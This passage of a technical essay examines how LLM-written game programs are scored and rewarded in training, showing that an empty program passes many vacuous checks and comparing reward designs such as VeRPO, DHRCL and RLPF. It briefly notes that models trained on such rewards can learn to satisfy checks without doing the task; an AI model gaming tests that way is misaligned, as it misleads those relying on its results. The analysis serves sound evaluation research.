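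Coding agents, which can run and revise their work, have had similar trouble with larger games. *GameCraft-Bench* (2026) tested seven combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, on complete games for the Godot engine. The agents often produced games that ran but didn't consistently implement the requested mechanics.

Results are much better for board and card games when the model can repair its program. Aguilar Martín used models from the GPT-5.4 family and allowed at most five rounds of repair. The programs for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four matched every state change in the recorded games.

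*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* reports the largest test of this kind. A language model wrote C++ programs for 38 known games, including chess, Go and Kuhn poker, from the rules on Wikipedia. It could see compiler errors and try again up to 100 times. The researchers then ran 10,000 playthroughs, using both random play and search, and compared the legal actions in every position reached with those of a human-written program. All 38 programs passed this comparison, as well as checks on whether games ended and whether the payoffs favoured one seat.

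That is far from GPT-4o's 33.8%, though these are well-known games with public implementations that the model may have seen. Also, none of the checks compares what the players observe, and the payoff check tests only symmetry and the range of possible values, so a Kuhn poker program that ranks the cards backwards could have passed too.

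## How much does a single score hide?

Serapio and colleagues also combine the tiers into one overall score for each model. The original Qwen gets 47.3%, the fully trained version 53.2% and GPT-4o 66.7%. About 90% of the trained version's points come from static checks and random play, and its programs pass only 14.4% of the scenarios, so it would be a mistake to read 53.2% as getting about half of a game right.

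### Two averages of the same results

The overall scores are plain averages. Averaging the tiers within each game and then averaging the seven games reproduces all five published scores to the first decimal place.

The training reward weights static checks at 0.15, random play at 0.25, and scenarios and hidden information at 0.30 each. Serapio and colleagues chose these weights to prioritize the rules of the game over the interface. Their evaluation pseudocode defines the same weights but returns the unweighted average.

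The difference is easy to see in one game. In Quadranto, the fully trained Qwen scored 86.9% on static checks, 80.8% on random play, 15.2% on scenarios and 6.0% on hidden information. The plain average is

(86.9 + 80.8 + 15.2 + 6.0) / 4 = 47.2%.

With the training weights, the same results give

0.15 × 86.9 + 0.25 × 80.8 + 0.30 × 15.2 + 0.30 × 6.0 = 39.6%.

Only the first three weights apply to a game without hidden information. They add up to 0.70, so the weighted sum has to be divided by 0.70. The table shows the results for all seven games.

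| Model | Plain average (published) | With the training weights | Share of the plain average from static checks and random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 47.3% | 40.4% | 94% |
| Qwen, fine-tuning only | 49.0% | 42.1% | 94% |
| Qwen, GRPO only | 50.4% | 42.9% | 94% |
| Qwen, both | 53.2% | 45.9% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 60.2% | 82% |

Every model loses six to eight points, and their ranking stays the same. The gain from training shrinks from 5.9 points to 5.5. Static checks and random play account for 3.7 of the original 5.9 points. The weighted figures leave out the reward's gates, which give no credit for the later tiers when a program does badly on the earlier ones. With the gates, the scores could only stay the same or fall.

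The plain average also depends on which games the tester picks. Scenarios make up a third of the score in a game like chess but only a quarter in a card game, which has an extra tier for hidden information that hardly any program passes. Replacing Gin Rummy with a board game would therefore probably raise a model's overall score, even if the model hadn't improved.

### How many programs pass everything?

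Someone who wants to use a generated program needs to know how often the model writes one that passes every check. Serapio and colleagues don't report this full-pass rate, but their averages give an upper bound on it.

Suppose a share f of the programs for one game passes everything. Each of those programs scores 1 in every tier, and no other program scores below 0. The average for every tier must then be at least f, so

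f ≤ the lowest tier average for that game.

The fully trained Qwen's lowest average score on Quadranto is 6.0%, for hidden information, so at most 6% of its programs for that game can be fully correct. Averaged over the seven games, this upper limit is about 6% for the original Qwen, 12% for the fully trained version and 32% for GPT-4o. Because the number of programs must be whole, the limits are slightly lower, at 9, 19 and 53 programs out of 175.

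The share of programs that pass every scenario could be much lower than the score, as GPT-4o's results on generalized tic-tac-toe show. Its 25 programs passed every static check and every stress test. Each program had seven scenarios, and together they passed 140 of 175 runs (80%). The 35 failures could have come from five programs that failed all seven scenarios, which would leave 20 perfect programs, or from 15 programs that failed one scenario and ten that failed two, which would leave none. The published 80% fits both cases, so someone choosing a program can't tell from it whether any of the 25 passed every scenario.

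Researchers who test other kinds of generated code often report both figures. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, gives the share of problems a model solves completely on a single try and the average share of tests its programs pass.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a working program and its documentation, without the source code, and asked them to rebuild it from scratch. The 200 tasks ranged from small command-line tools to the database SQLite. In the May 2026 results, no model passed every test on any task, so a score that counted only full passes would be zero for all nine. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

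Yang and colleagues also report the share of tests passed, but they consider it meaningful only for comparing models. One failed test can point to a fundamental flaw, and the share doesn't reliably track how much of the program works.

Their results also show the main drawback of a full-pass rate. All nine models scored zero, so the rate gave no way to compare them. Six still scored zero when the threshold was lowered to 95% of the tests.

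A full-pass rate also depends heavily on the number of tests. A typical *ProgramBench* task has 770 tests. If a program had a 99.9% chance of passing each one independently, it would pass all 770 only 46% of the time. A card game in the four-tier suite has about 21 checks, and the same program would pass them all 98% of the time. Real tests aren't independent, but full-pass rates from suites of such different sizes still aren't comparable.

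### A program that does nothing

A score of 53.2% also needs a baseline. The following program works for any game because the game it defines ends before anyone moves.

```python
def get_initial_state(): return {}
def apply_action(state, action): return dict(state)
def get_current_player(state): return -4
def get_player_name(player_id): return "Player"
def get_rewards(state): return [0.0, 0.0]
def get_legal_actions(state): return []
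def get_observations(state): return [{}, {}]
def resample_history(record, player_id): return []
```

According to the published pseudocode, the program passes all seven static checks. It compiles, has the required functions, and returns the right type from each one. The empty list it returns counts as a list of strings because it contains nothing that isn't a string.

The program also passes all the stress tests. It never crashes, and its finished game correctly has no legal actions. The other three properties concern actions or unfinished games, which never occur, so it passes those tests trivially.

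The scenarios do catch it. Whatever the actions, the game is over, both rewards are zero and nobody has won. It therefore fails any scenario that expects a winner or expects play to continue, which covers all 13 published ones. It might pass a scenario that expects a draw, but this calculation gives it zero for scenarios and zero for hidden information. It then scores two-thirds in each game without hidden information and one-half in each of the others:

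(4 × 66.7 + 3 × 50) / 7 = 59.5%.

The do-nothing program scores higher overall than any version of Qwen, and it beats the fully trained model in every game except Y. It ties with GPT-4o on Y and beats it on Gin Rummy, by 50.0% to 46.3%. With the training weights, the do-nothing program still beats the fully trained model overall, by 49.8% to 45.9%.

This is a calculation from the pseudocode, not a test run, and the released code may treat an empty game differently. The published scores are consistent with the stress tests giving credit for checks that never ran. GPT-4o's published Gin Rummy program crashes and never finishes a game. It would score 80% if the check on finished games passes anyway and 60% if it doesn't. GPT-4o's 25 Gin Rummy programs averaged 80.0%.

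The hidden-information tier seems unlikely to give the same kind of credit, because Qwen's placeholder resamplers that return an empty list would then have earned it too, and Qwen's scores in that tier would probably be much higher than 2% to 5%. If the tier did give that credit, the do-nothing program would reach 70.2% and beat GPT-4o overall.

A slightly more complete program would score even higher on generalized tic-tac-toe. Suppose it lets players take turns until the board is full and then declares a draw, so nobody can ever win. It would pass every static check and stress test, plus the two scenarios in which the game should continue. It would average 76.2%, compared with 64.2% for the best version of Qwen.

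Other benchmarks have had the same problem. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined τ-bench, which tests AI agents on customer-service tasks. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and an agent that does nothing passes them. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

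Zhu and colleagues also found that KernelBench, a benchmark of generated code for graphics chips, overestimated how often the code was right by 31 percentage points because its random tests weren't thorough enough. They give the example of ReLU, a function that returns zero for every negative number. Testing it on random negative inputs wouldn't catch a faulty version that always returns zero.

Yang and colleagues dealt with this by discarding any test that a dummy program could pass. A game tester can't simply do the same, because those tests can still reveal when a real program crashes or overwrites an old state. Failing any check that had no cases, the remedy for vacuous passes, works better here. The do-nothing program would then pass two of the five stress tests and average 41.7%, below all the published scores. The models would also lose some points, but nobody can work out how many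 from the averages alone.

If the scores are rescaled so that doing nothing earns 0 and a full pass earns 100, GPT-4o gets 18 and the fully trained Qwen gets −16.

### Trading one tier against another

The do-nothing program scores well because an average lets strength in one tier make up for weakness in another. Economists know this problem from composite indicators, which combine several statistics into one number to rank countries. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), produced by the OECD and the European Commission's research centre.

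One example compares two countries on four measures. The first scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the second scores 6 on all four. Both add up to 24, so a plain average ranks them equally even though conditions in the two countries are very different.

The weights in a weighted sum act as exchange rates between its parts, although people usually choose them to express how important each part is. In a card game with five scenarios, the plain average makes one scenario worth 1.4 static checks, and the training weights make it worth 2.8. Either way, a program can make up for giving the pot to the wrong player by returning more of the right data types. Equal weights set an exchange rate too, and the OECD handbook calls all weights value judgements.

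Another problem is that a composite score counts the same thing twice when two of its measures largely overlap. A program that doesn't load fails in all four tiers, so one missing bracket can lower the score as much as getting everything wrong.

The table compares five ways to combine the tiers, using invented Kuhn poker programs. Tier scores are in the usual order: static checks, random play, scenarios, hidden information. The gates are the same as in the training reward, which counts scenarios and hidden information only if the random play score is at least 50%.

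| Program | Tier scores | Plain average | Weighted sum | Weighted sum with gates | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets one rule wrong | 100, 100, 80, 100 | 95 | 94 | 94 | 95 | 80 |
| Crashes in a rare hand | 100, 80, 100, 100 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 80 |
| Breaks three general properties | 100, 40, 100, 100 | 85 | 85 | 25 | 80 | 40 |
| Ranks the cards backwards | 100, 100, 20, 100 | 80 | 76 | 76 | 67 | 20 |
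| Has a placeholder resampler | 100, 100, 100, 0 | 75 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Does nothing | 100, 100, 0, 0 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The plain average gives 80% to a program that pays the wrong player at nearly every showdown. Its one practical advantage is that anyone can calculate it from the published tier averages. Anyone can calculate the weighted sum from them too, but somebody has to justify the weights, which here lower the score of the program with the backwards cards by only four points.

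Gates save time because the tester needn't run scenarios on a program that keeps crashing, but they can make scores misleading. The program that breaks three general properties gets every rule right, yet it scores 25%, less than the program that does nothing. Fixing one of its three bugs would raise its score to 90%.

The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, so a weak tier pulls the result down much further. In the OECD's example, it gives the uneven country 2.14 and the even one 6. It also creates more incentive to improve weak areas, since raising one of the uneven country's scores from 1 to 2 increases its result by 19%, while raising one of the even country's from 6 to 7 adds only 4%. But the program with the backwards cards still gets 67%, and a zero in any tier makes the whole score zero, so a program with perfect rules and no resampler scores the same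 as one that does nothing.

If the score is the minimum across the tiers, a strong tier can't offset a weak one, but the tester learns nothing about the three tiers other than the lowest-scoring one. The tester also can't distinguish a wrong rule from a rare crash. The minimum, too, is zero for the program that lacks only a resampler.

None of the six programs has a full pass. That result is enough for someone who needs a finished program, but a developer can't use it to tell which program needs the least work. Requiring a full pass also leaves no room for mistakes in the tests, since one wrong scenario is enough to fail a correct program.

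The OECD handbook draws on Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting systems, to argue that there may be no perfect rule for combining several rankings. It recommends that people explain their choice of method and show how the results change under other methods. In its example, an index of countries' technological achievement, South Korea ranked fifth with equal weights and second with weights that experts chose by comparing the measures in pairs.

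### What to report

The table below compares three of the published models against a baseline, the do-nothing program.

| | Qwen, original | Qwen, both stages | GPT-4o | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static checks | 77.5% | 86.3% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Random play | 70.2% | 75.1% | 84.6% | 100% |
| Scenarios | 8.5% | 14.4% | 33.8% | 0% |
| Hidden information | 3.3% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 0% |
| Programs with a full pass | At most 9 of 175 | At most 19 of 175 | At most 53 of 175 | None |
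| Worst game for scenarios | Converge, 0% | Converge and Gin Rummy, 0% | Gin Rummy, 0% | All, 0% |
| Plain average | 47.3% | 53.2% | 66.7% | 59.5% |
| Average with the training weights | 40.4% | 45.9% | 60.2% | 49.8% |

The tier scores show where programs fail. The baseline, a program with no game in it, gets 100% on the first two rows, so differences between the models on those rows are weak evidence of whether they can write a game.

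The worst game matters because averages over games hide failures, just as averages over tiers do. GPT-4o averages 33.8% on scenarios, but none of its Gin Rummy programs passed a scenario, so that average is no use to someone who wants a Gin Rummy program.

The row for full passes should give the actual number, which the developers of a suite can count directly. They should also publish each program's tier scores so that readers can apply any rule they like. The geometric mean, the minimum, the gates and the full-pass rate can't be worked out from averages.

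If a report includes an overall score, it should state the weights and check whether the ranking holds under other weights. Much of the ranking of these models does. Under any weights, GPT-4o comes first and the fully trained Qwen beats the original. Another method compares the models in pairs and counts how many tiers each one wins, much as Condorcet proposed for voting in the 18th century. It lets no tier offset another, and it gives the same order as the published scores.

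The ranking of the two partly trained versions is much less robust. GRPO alone beats fine-tuning alone in the published averages, 50.4% to 49.0%. But fine-tuning leads on scenarios alone, 9.4% to 8.4%, and in the plain average without Gin Rummy, 53.5% to 52.6%.

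## Which combination works as a training reward?

Anyone who distrusts a combined score can look at the separate tiers, but GRPO uses only the total, so a flaw in how the tiers are combined affects what the model learns.

### The published reward

The reward code by Serapio and colleagues runs the tiers in order and can stop early:

- A program that doesn't load, or whose tests take more than 60 seconds, gets zero.
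- A program that fails the first tier gets 0.15 times its static score and nothing else.
- A program that passes the first tier also gets 0.25 times its stress score. If that score is below 0.5, the tests stop there.
- Otherwise the program also gets 0.30 times its scenario score. In games with hidden information, it can earn up to 0.30 more for its resampler, unless the resampler is a placeholder.

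For a game without hidden information, the rescaled weights are about 0.21, 0.36 and 0.43.

It is unclear what counts as failing the first tier. The paper says that the tier "must pass", but the published code tests this with a function that isn't shown. Suppose a Kuhn poker program is perfect except that it returns its rewards as `[0, 0]` instead of `[0.0, 0.0]`, which fails one of the seven static checks. If all seven must pass, its reward is 0.15 × 6/7, or about 0.13. If the program only has to define the required functions, its reward is about 0.98.

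The paper also mentions a penalty for placeholder resamplers, but the code subtracts nothing. A placeholder gets zero for the fourth tier, the same as a serious attempt that fails all four checks, so the model gains nothing from a serious attempt unless it passes at least one check.

The table shows the rewards of four invented Kuhn poker programs, assuming five stress checks. It also assumes that a check passes if its situation never comes up, as the pseudocode suggests.

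| Program | Tiers that count | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but loops forever after "check, bet, call" | None | 0 |
| Has no `apply_action` | Static 1/7 | 0.02 |
| Has an `apply_action` that always crashes | Static 1, stress 0.8, scenarios 0, information 0 | 0.35 |
| Correct rules and resampler, but breaks three of the five stress properties | Static 1, stress 0.4 | 0.25 |

The first program needs the least repair but gets the lowest reward. Twenty random playthroughs have a 93% chance of reaching the loop, and the resulting timeout cancels all the program's other points.

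The third program can't play a single move, yet it scores higher than the fourth, which gets every rule right. This happens because checks with nothing to test count as passes, which gets the third program through the gate.

A single mistake could produce the fourth program. Suppose its states share one list of past actions, as in the `copy()` bug described earlier. If the harness applies each action twice to check that the result is the same, the action is added to the list twice. Besides altering the old state, this could crash the game in some playthroughs and leave it without legal moves in others. The program could still pass every scenario, because the scenarios never go back to an old state.

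### From rewards to advantages

GRPO turns each program's reward into an advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is the program's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative one less likely. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a side effect. Suppose the eight programs differ in only one tier, which has weight w. Each reward is then r = c + w × s, where s is the program's score in that tier and c is the same for all eight. The group's mean is c + w × mean(s), and its standard deviation is w × sd(s). The advantage is

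A = w × (s − mean(s)) / (w × sd(s)) = (s − mean(s)) / sd(s).

The weight has cancelled out. The next table shows three groups in which three programs do better than the other five, and everything else is equal.

| What the three better programs pass | Difference in reward | Their advantage | Advantage of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more static check | 0.02 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One more scenario | 0.06 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
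| All four resampler checks instead of none | 0.30 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

So in groups like these, GRPO rewards returning the right data type as strongly as writing a working resampler. The weights matter only when programs in the same group differ in more than one tier.

Even then, changing a weight can change which programs GRPO favors without changing how strongly it favors them. Suppose four programs pass one more scenario than the other four, which adds 0.06 to their rewards, but fail one more stress check, which subtracts 0.05. Their rewards are only 0.01 higher, yet their advantage is +1 and that of the others is −1. If the weight on scenarios were 0.24 instead of 0.30, the extra scenario would add only 0.048, the signs would flip, and GRPO would favor the other four just as strongly.

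The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* does this to keep one chance fluctuation in a program's running time from having a large effect on training. In the groups above, the better programs would then have an advantage of 0.01 for the static check, 0.04 for the scenario and 0.19 for the resampler, in proportion to the weights.

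Another remedy is to normalise each tier separately and add the results afterwards. GDPO, a variant of GRPO for training with several rewards, takes this approach. In symbols, before any further rescaling:

A = Σ w × (s − mean(s)) / sd(s),

with one term for each tier. The weights no longer cancel out. The extra static check now gives an advantage of 0.15 × 1.29, or 0.19, and the extra scenario gives 0.39. In the group where the two tiers conflict, the advantages shrink from ±1 to ±0.05, which better reflects how close the programs are.

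Separate normalisation still exaggerates rare differences within a tier. If only one of eight programs passes a single resampler check by luck, its normalised score in that tier is √7, or about 2.6, the same as if it had passed all four. With a weight of 0.30, that raises its advantage by 0.79, twice what the extra scenario added. Such lucky passes seem likely in the fourth tier, where most of the resamplers did no real work.

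The amount of training matters too. Serapio and colleagues made two passes over 23 training games. If each game supplied one prompt, the model learned from only 46 groups of eight programs, 368 in total. It could not have learned much from so few examples under any reward formula.

### The dispute over partial credit

The tiered reward gives partial credit, and researchers disagree about whether that helps. The main alternative is a full-pass reward, which is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

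Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared a full-pass reward with the pass rate, the share of tests that a program passes. They trained three models with GRPO on 3,521 programming problems and tested them on 403 others. They repeated the experiment on one model with RLOO, a related method that compares each program's reward with the average reward of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

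| Model and method | One try: full-pass reward | One try: pass-rate reward | 16 tries: full-pass reward | 16 tries: pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

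With GRPO on the first model, the pass-rate reward produced faster progress at first, but its lead disappeared as training went on. On a single try, the two rewards performed about equally except with Qwen3-4B, which did better with the full-pass reward. With 16 tries, the full-pass reward was ahead in all four comparisons, though only by about two points, or seven to nine problems.

Two refinements didn't help either. Giving harder tests more weight produced 40.4% on a single try, and using the pass rate for only the first third of training produced 40.6%, the same as using the full-pass reward throughout.

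The pass rate did distinguish between programs. Of the groups whose rewards differed at all, 77.5% contained at least three different reward values. Li and colleagues therefore looked at which programs it favoured. They took 392 problems on which every program in the group had failed at least one test, and found a correct solution to each. For each problem, they made one small training update from the group and measured whether the model became more likely to write the correct solution. On average, the probability hardly changed, but it rose clearly when they added a rewritten version of the correct solution to the group.

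Their explanation is that a high pass rate doesn't mean a program is nearly right. One example task is to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12,345. One program multiplies everything together and divides by each number in turn. It passes 84% of the tests before the numbers get so large that it runs out of time. Another program is closer to the proper solution but passes fewer tests because of a logical error, so training on the pass rate reinforces the first program and discourages the second.

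To see how common this is, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 sort the failed programs into nearly correct ones, which a small fix could repair, and ones with a fundamentally unhelpful approach. In 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%), at least one unhelpful program had a positive advantage while at least one nearly correct program had a negative one.

That figure is less informative than it looks, because a group needs only one such pair among its 16 programs to count. If a group were evenly split between the two kinds and the pass rates were random, it would almost certainly contain such a pair. The figure shows that conflicts are common, but it doesn't measure how much they slow learning. The test with the correct solutions is better evidence, though it measures only single updates from one early point in training.

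### Correcting for easy tests

Wang, Liu and colleagues (*Beyond Binary*, 2026) agree that the raw pass rate can do harm, but they attribute the harm to the number of easy tests. They count a test as easy if over 80% of the model's programs pass it. With Qwen3-8B, more than 90% of the tests were already easy for 53% of the problems in one dataset. On such problems, a program can score above the group's average by passing a few more easy tests, without making progress on the hard ones.

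Their method, VeRPO, gives test j the weight

w_j = exp(−αρ_j) / (N_j + δ),

where ρ_j is the share of the group's programs that pass the test. The numerator favours hard tests, and α, which they set to 2, controls how strongly. N_j is roughly the number of tests of similar difficulty:

N_j = Σ exp(−(ρ_j − ρ_k)² / 2σ²),

where the sum covers every test k and σ sets how close two tests must be to count as similar. The small constant δ keeps the division stable. Dividing by N_j means that 100 equally easy tests together count about as much as one.

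Wang and colleagues give an example with 100 easy tests, which 95% of programs pass, and ten hard ones, which 20% pass.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tests passed | 90 | 50 |
| Hard tests passed | 0 | 5 |
| Pass rate | 82% | 50% |
| Reward with weights for difficulty only | 13.5 | 10.9 |
| Reward with VeRPO's weights | 0.14 | 0.41 |

Weighting by difficulty alone isn't enough to put program B ahead, because there are so many easy tests.

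VeRPO also adds a full-pass term:

A = A_full + β × A_partial.

A_full compares the programs' full-pass rewards, and A_partial compares their weighted partial credit. Both subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues set β to 1, so the two terms count equally.

Their largest gain came on Codeforces competition problems, when Qwen3-8B could make up to four attempts and see the test results after each one.

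| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GRPO with a full-pass reward | 31.6% |
| Raw pass rate only | 29.4% |
| VeRPO's partial credit only | 37.6% |
| VeRPO's full-pass term only | 34.7% |
| Raw pass rate plus VeRPO's full-pass term | 35.8% |
| Complete VeRPO | 40.4% |

Partial credit accounts for 5.8 points of the 8.8-point gain. Without it, VeRPO still beats ordinary GRPO by 3.1 points, perhaps because its full-pass term gives less reward to solutions that take more attempts. The complete method fell to 38.1% when Wang and colleagues restored division by the standard deviation.

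The gains were much smaller when the model had only one attempt per problem in both training and evaluation. In that setting, VeRPO beat the full-pass reward by an average of 1.3 points across six benchmarks.

### Can both results be right?

Another group, Wang, Li and Cheng (2026), has since tested all three rewards under the same conditions in *DHRCL*. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on the same problems, with one attempt per problem and three training runs for each reward. The scores are averages over six benchmarks.

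| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pass | 43.1% | 47.9% | 54.7% |
| Raw pass rate | 43.6% | 48.4% | 55.1% |
| VeRPO | 44.5% | 49.2% | 55.9% |

These results fit both earlier papers fairly well. The raw pass rate makes little difference when the model gets one attempt, and VeRPO adds roughly one point over the full-pass reward. The researchers ran this comparison to promote their own method, but they had no obvious reason to favour any of these three.

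Two differences between the papers could explain the rest of the disagreement. VeRPO's large gain came from training with several attempts and feedback, which Li and colleagues didn't test. Li and colleagues found the pass rate's clearest disadvantage when they sampled 16 independent programs per problem, but the other two papers report only the single-sample success rate. Partial credit might make a model's first answer slightly better while making its answers less varied. Settling this would require training the same models with all three rewards, with and without feedback, and reporting both measures.

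The two explanations for the harm are also compatible. VeRPO would probably reduce the reward of the program that multiplies the whole grid, because that program passes the small tests and fails the large ones. But no set of weights can raise the reward of a nearly correct program that fails every test because of one bug.

All this work uses one kind of test, in which a program reads an input and the grader checks its output. Nobody has run the same comparison on tiers, where a point for the right data type and a point for the right winner measure different things. The tiered reward avoids part of the problem that VeRPO addresses, because each tier's score is the share of its checks that a program passes, so adding 100 more static checks wouldn't give that tier more weight. The problem can still occur within a tier. If 90% of programs passed the two tic-tac-toe scenarios in which the game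 continues, and 10% passed each of the five that end in a win, VeRPO's weights would make a winning scenario worth about twice as much as one in which the game continues.

The conflict that Li and colleagues describe can also occur between tiers. If the third and fourth programs in the first table were in the same group, GRPO would favour the one that can't make a move over the one that gets the rules right.

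A full-pass reward would avoid that, but it wouldn't suit a weak model. If 5% of a model's programs pass everything, 66% of groups of eight contain no full pass, and the model learns nothing from them. If only 1% pass everything, 92% of groups contain no full pass. Serapio and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model was probably in or below this range on most games, so it needed partial credit to learn at all.

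### Stages and gates

Other researchers have used the order of the checks to assign partial credit. In *EARL*, Shi and Gao (2025) trained a model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Their reward function tests, in order, whether the code compiles, whether its inputs and outputs match the specification, and whether the circuit behaves correctly. They also leave out groups in which every program earns a reward or none does.

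On the RTLLM benchmark, their 7-billion-parameter model produced a working circuit within five tries 68.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the best earlier model in their table. But they also limited training to the tokens (short pieces of code) the model was most uncertain about, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the staged reward.

Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, used a ladder of fixed rewards to train Qwen3-32B to write fast programs.

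| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No program in the answer | −0.05 |
| Doesn't compile | 0 |
| Crashes | 0.05 |
| Runs but gives a wrong answer | 0.10 |
| Correct | 0.15 to 1.26, depending on speed |

The gap between 0.10 and 0.15 guarantees that every correct program scores higher than every wrong one. The four-tier reward does not guarantee this for the rules, as the first table shows.

A correct program can still get a negative advantage, even though the order of the rewards is guaranteed. Suppose four programs in a group are wrong, two are correct but slow, and two match an expert's speed. If each program earns 0.10, 0.15 or 1.26 respectively, the advantages are −0.61, −0.51 and +1.73, so GRPO discourages the slow correct programs almost as much as the wrong ones. That may be acceptable when the goal is speed and the model can already write fast programs, but a reward for following rules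 should leave a larger gap between wrong and correct programs.

The results on 306 test problems favour the full design, though each version had only one training run.

| Reward | Correct | Correct and faster than the baseline program |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% |
| Speed only | 37.9% | 31.7% |
| Full reward | 54.6% | 46.4% |
| Full reward without the ladder for failures | 39.5% | 31.1% |
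| Full reward without the bonus for matching the expert | 39.9% | 31.1% |

Removing the ladder lowered correctness by 15 points, but the ladder may not account for that whole difference. Removing a bonus of 0.10 for matching the expert had almost the same effect, and the simple correctness reward, which has neither the ladder nor the bonus, reached 50.0%. Chance differences between training runs probably explain at least some of this. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't establish that each part is necessary.

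A reward can also change over time. DHRCL, the method that Wang, Li and Cheng were promoting, has three stages. The first emphasises syntax, the second emphasises running without errors, and the third emphasises passing tests and resembling a reference solution. The pass rate counts fully throughout. In the first stage, the reward is

r = pass rate + syntax + α × (execution + similarity),

where α is the average syntax score of all the programs in the current batch. The later goals therefore gain weight gradually as the model's syntax improves, with no fixed threshold. Training moves to the next stage when the model's score on separate validation problems stops rising.

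With Qwen3-8B, adding the same four parts with fixed weights gave an average of 49.1%, switching stages at preset times gave 49.6%, and switching when progress stopped gave 50.3%. The gain is modest but larger than the 0.2 to 0.3 point variation between runs. The untrained model already wrote valid syntax 88% of the time, so a weaker model might benefit more from the early stages. Consistent with this, the method's lead over VeRPO was 1.3 points for the smallest model and 0.7 for the largest.

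*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* provides the most direct comparison of combination rules. It trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs that were both correct and fast, and judged speed during training against the quickest 30% of human solutions.

| Reward | Correct | Correct and in the faster half of human solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, with the improved tests | 46.9% | 20.6% |
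| One reward for being both correct and fast | 46.2% | 31.3% |
| Credit for being correct, then more for also being fast | 47.6% | 29.8% |
| Separate credit for each, added together | 35.8% | 25.4% |
| Each goal as a separate training task | 30.3% | 21.8% |
| Speed only | 0% | 0% |

The summed reward did badly because a fast but wrong program could still earn credit. Making speed count only for correct programs raised correctness by about 12 points. The simplest version of this rule, which used a yes-or-no speed condition, worked best. Replacing that condition with a continuous score left the share of correct programs at 47.6%, but the share that were also in the faster half fell from 29.8% to 24.3%. The researchers suspect that small timing errors affected the continuous score more.

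The four-tier reward has a gate before the rule checks, but it adds the scores from the rule checks and the hidden-information checks with no gate between them. A Kuhn poker program that ranks the cards backwards can therefore earn the full 0.30 for its resampler, much like a program getting credit for speed when its answer is wrong.

### A reward worth testing

These results suggest a different formula for the four tiers. Let S1 to S4 be the tier scores of a program that has passed the interface checks:

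r = 0.15 × S1 + 0.25 × S2 + 0.30 × S2 × S3 + 0.30 × S2 × S3 × S4.

Each of the last two tiers now counts in proportion to the scores before it, much as α works in DHRCL. The reward no longer jumps at a stress score of 0.5, and a perfect program still gets 1.

| Kuhn poker program | Published reward | With the new formula |
|---|---|---|
| `apply_action` always crashes | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Correct rules and resampler, breaks three stress properties | 0.25 | 0.49 |
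| Ranks the cards backwards | 0.76 | 0.52 |

The program with the correct rules now scores higher than the one that can't make a move. If the tester also marked every stress check that had no cases as failed, the score of the program that always crashes would drop to 0.20.

A bonus of 1 for passing every check, similar to VeRPO's extra term, would put a large gap between the rewards of programs that pass everything and those that don't. Subtracting the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation would preserve the size of that gap.

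A drawback of the formula is that a weak model would learn little about hidden information until it had learned most of the rules. If a program passes one scenario in five, a perfect resampler adds at most 0.06 to its reward. Learning the rules first may be right, but a developer who disagreed could drop S3 from the last term.

Nobody has tested this formula. A fair trial would compare it with the published reward by training the same model on the same games, with several runs for each reward. Because models can learn to satisfy checks without doing the task, the final comparison should use scenarios that neither reward included.

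## Is a program that passes fit for use?

Even passing every test on new scenarios wouldn't show how well a search plays with the program. Serapio and colleagues acknowledge that a program could pass their tests and still contain small bugs that lead a search to bad moves. To measure how well the search plays, researchers have to run it on the generated program and play the chosen moves in the real game, as two studies of board and card games have done.

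### Accuracy and play in ten games

Lehrach and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, write programs for ten games and repair them against five recorded playthroughs per game. They then tested the programs on 10,000 new steps from 100 playthroughs, in which each player either moved at random or chose moves by running a search on the true program. Transition accuracy is the share of checks on states, observations, rewards and legal actions that a program passes. Inference accuracy is the share of round-trip tests that its resampler passes.

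Five programs were generated for each game, and each match used one picked at random from those that passed an automatic filter. A search using the generated program played against the same kind of search using the true program, and also against Gemini choosing its own moves. A player forfeited by crashing, making an illegal move or running out of time. The table averages the results from both seats.

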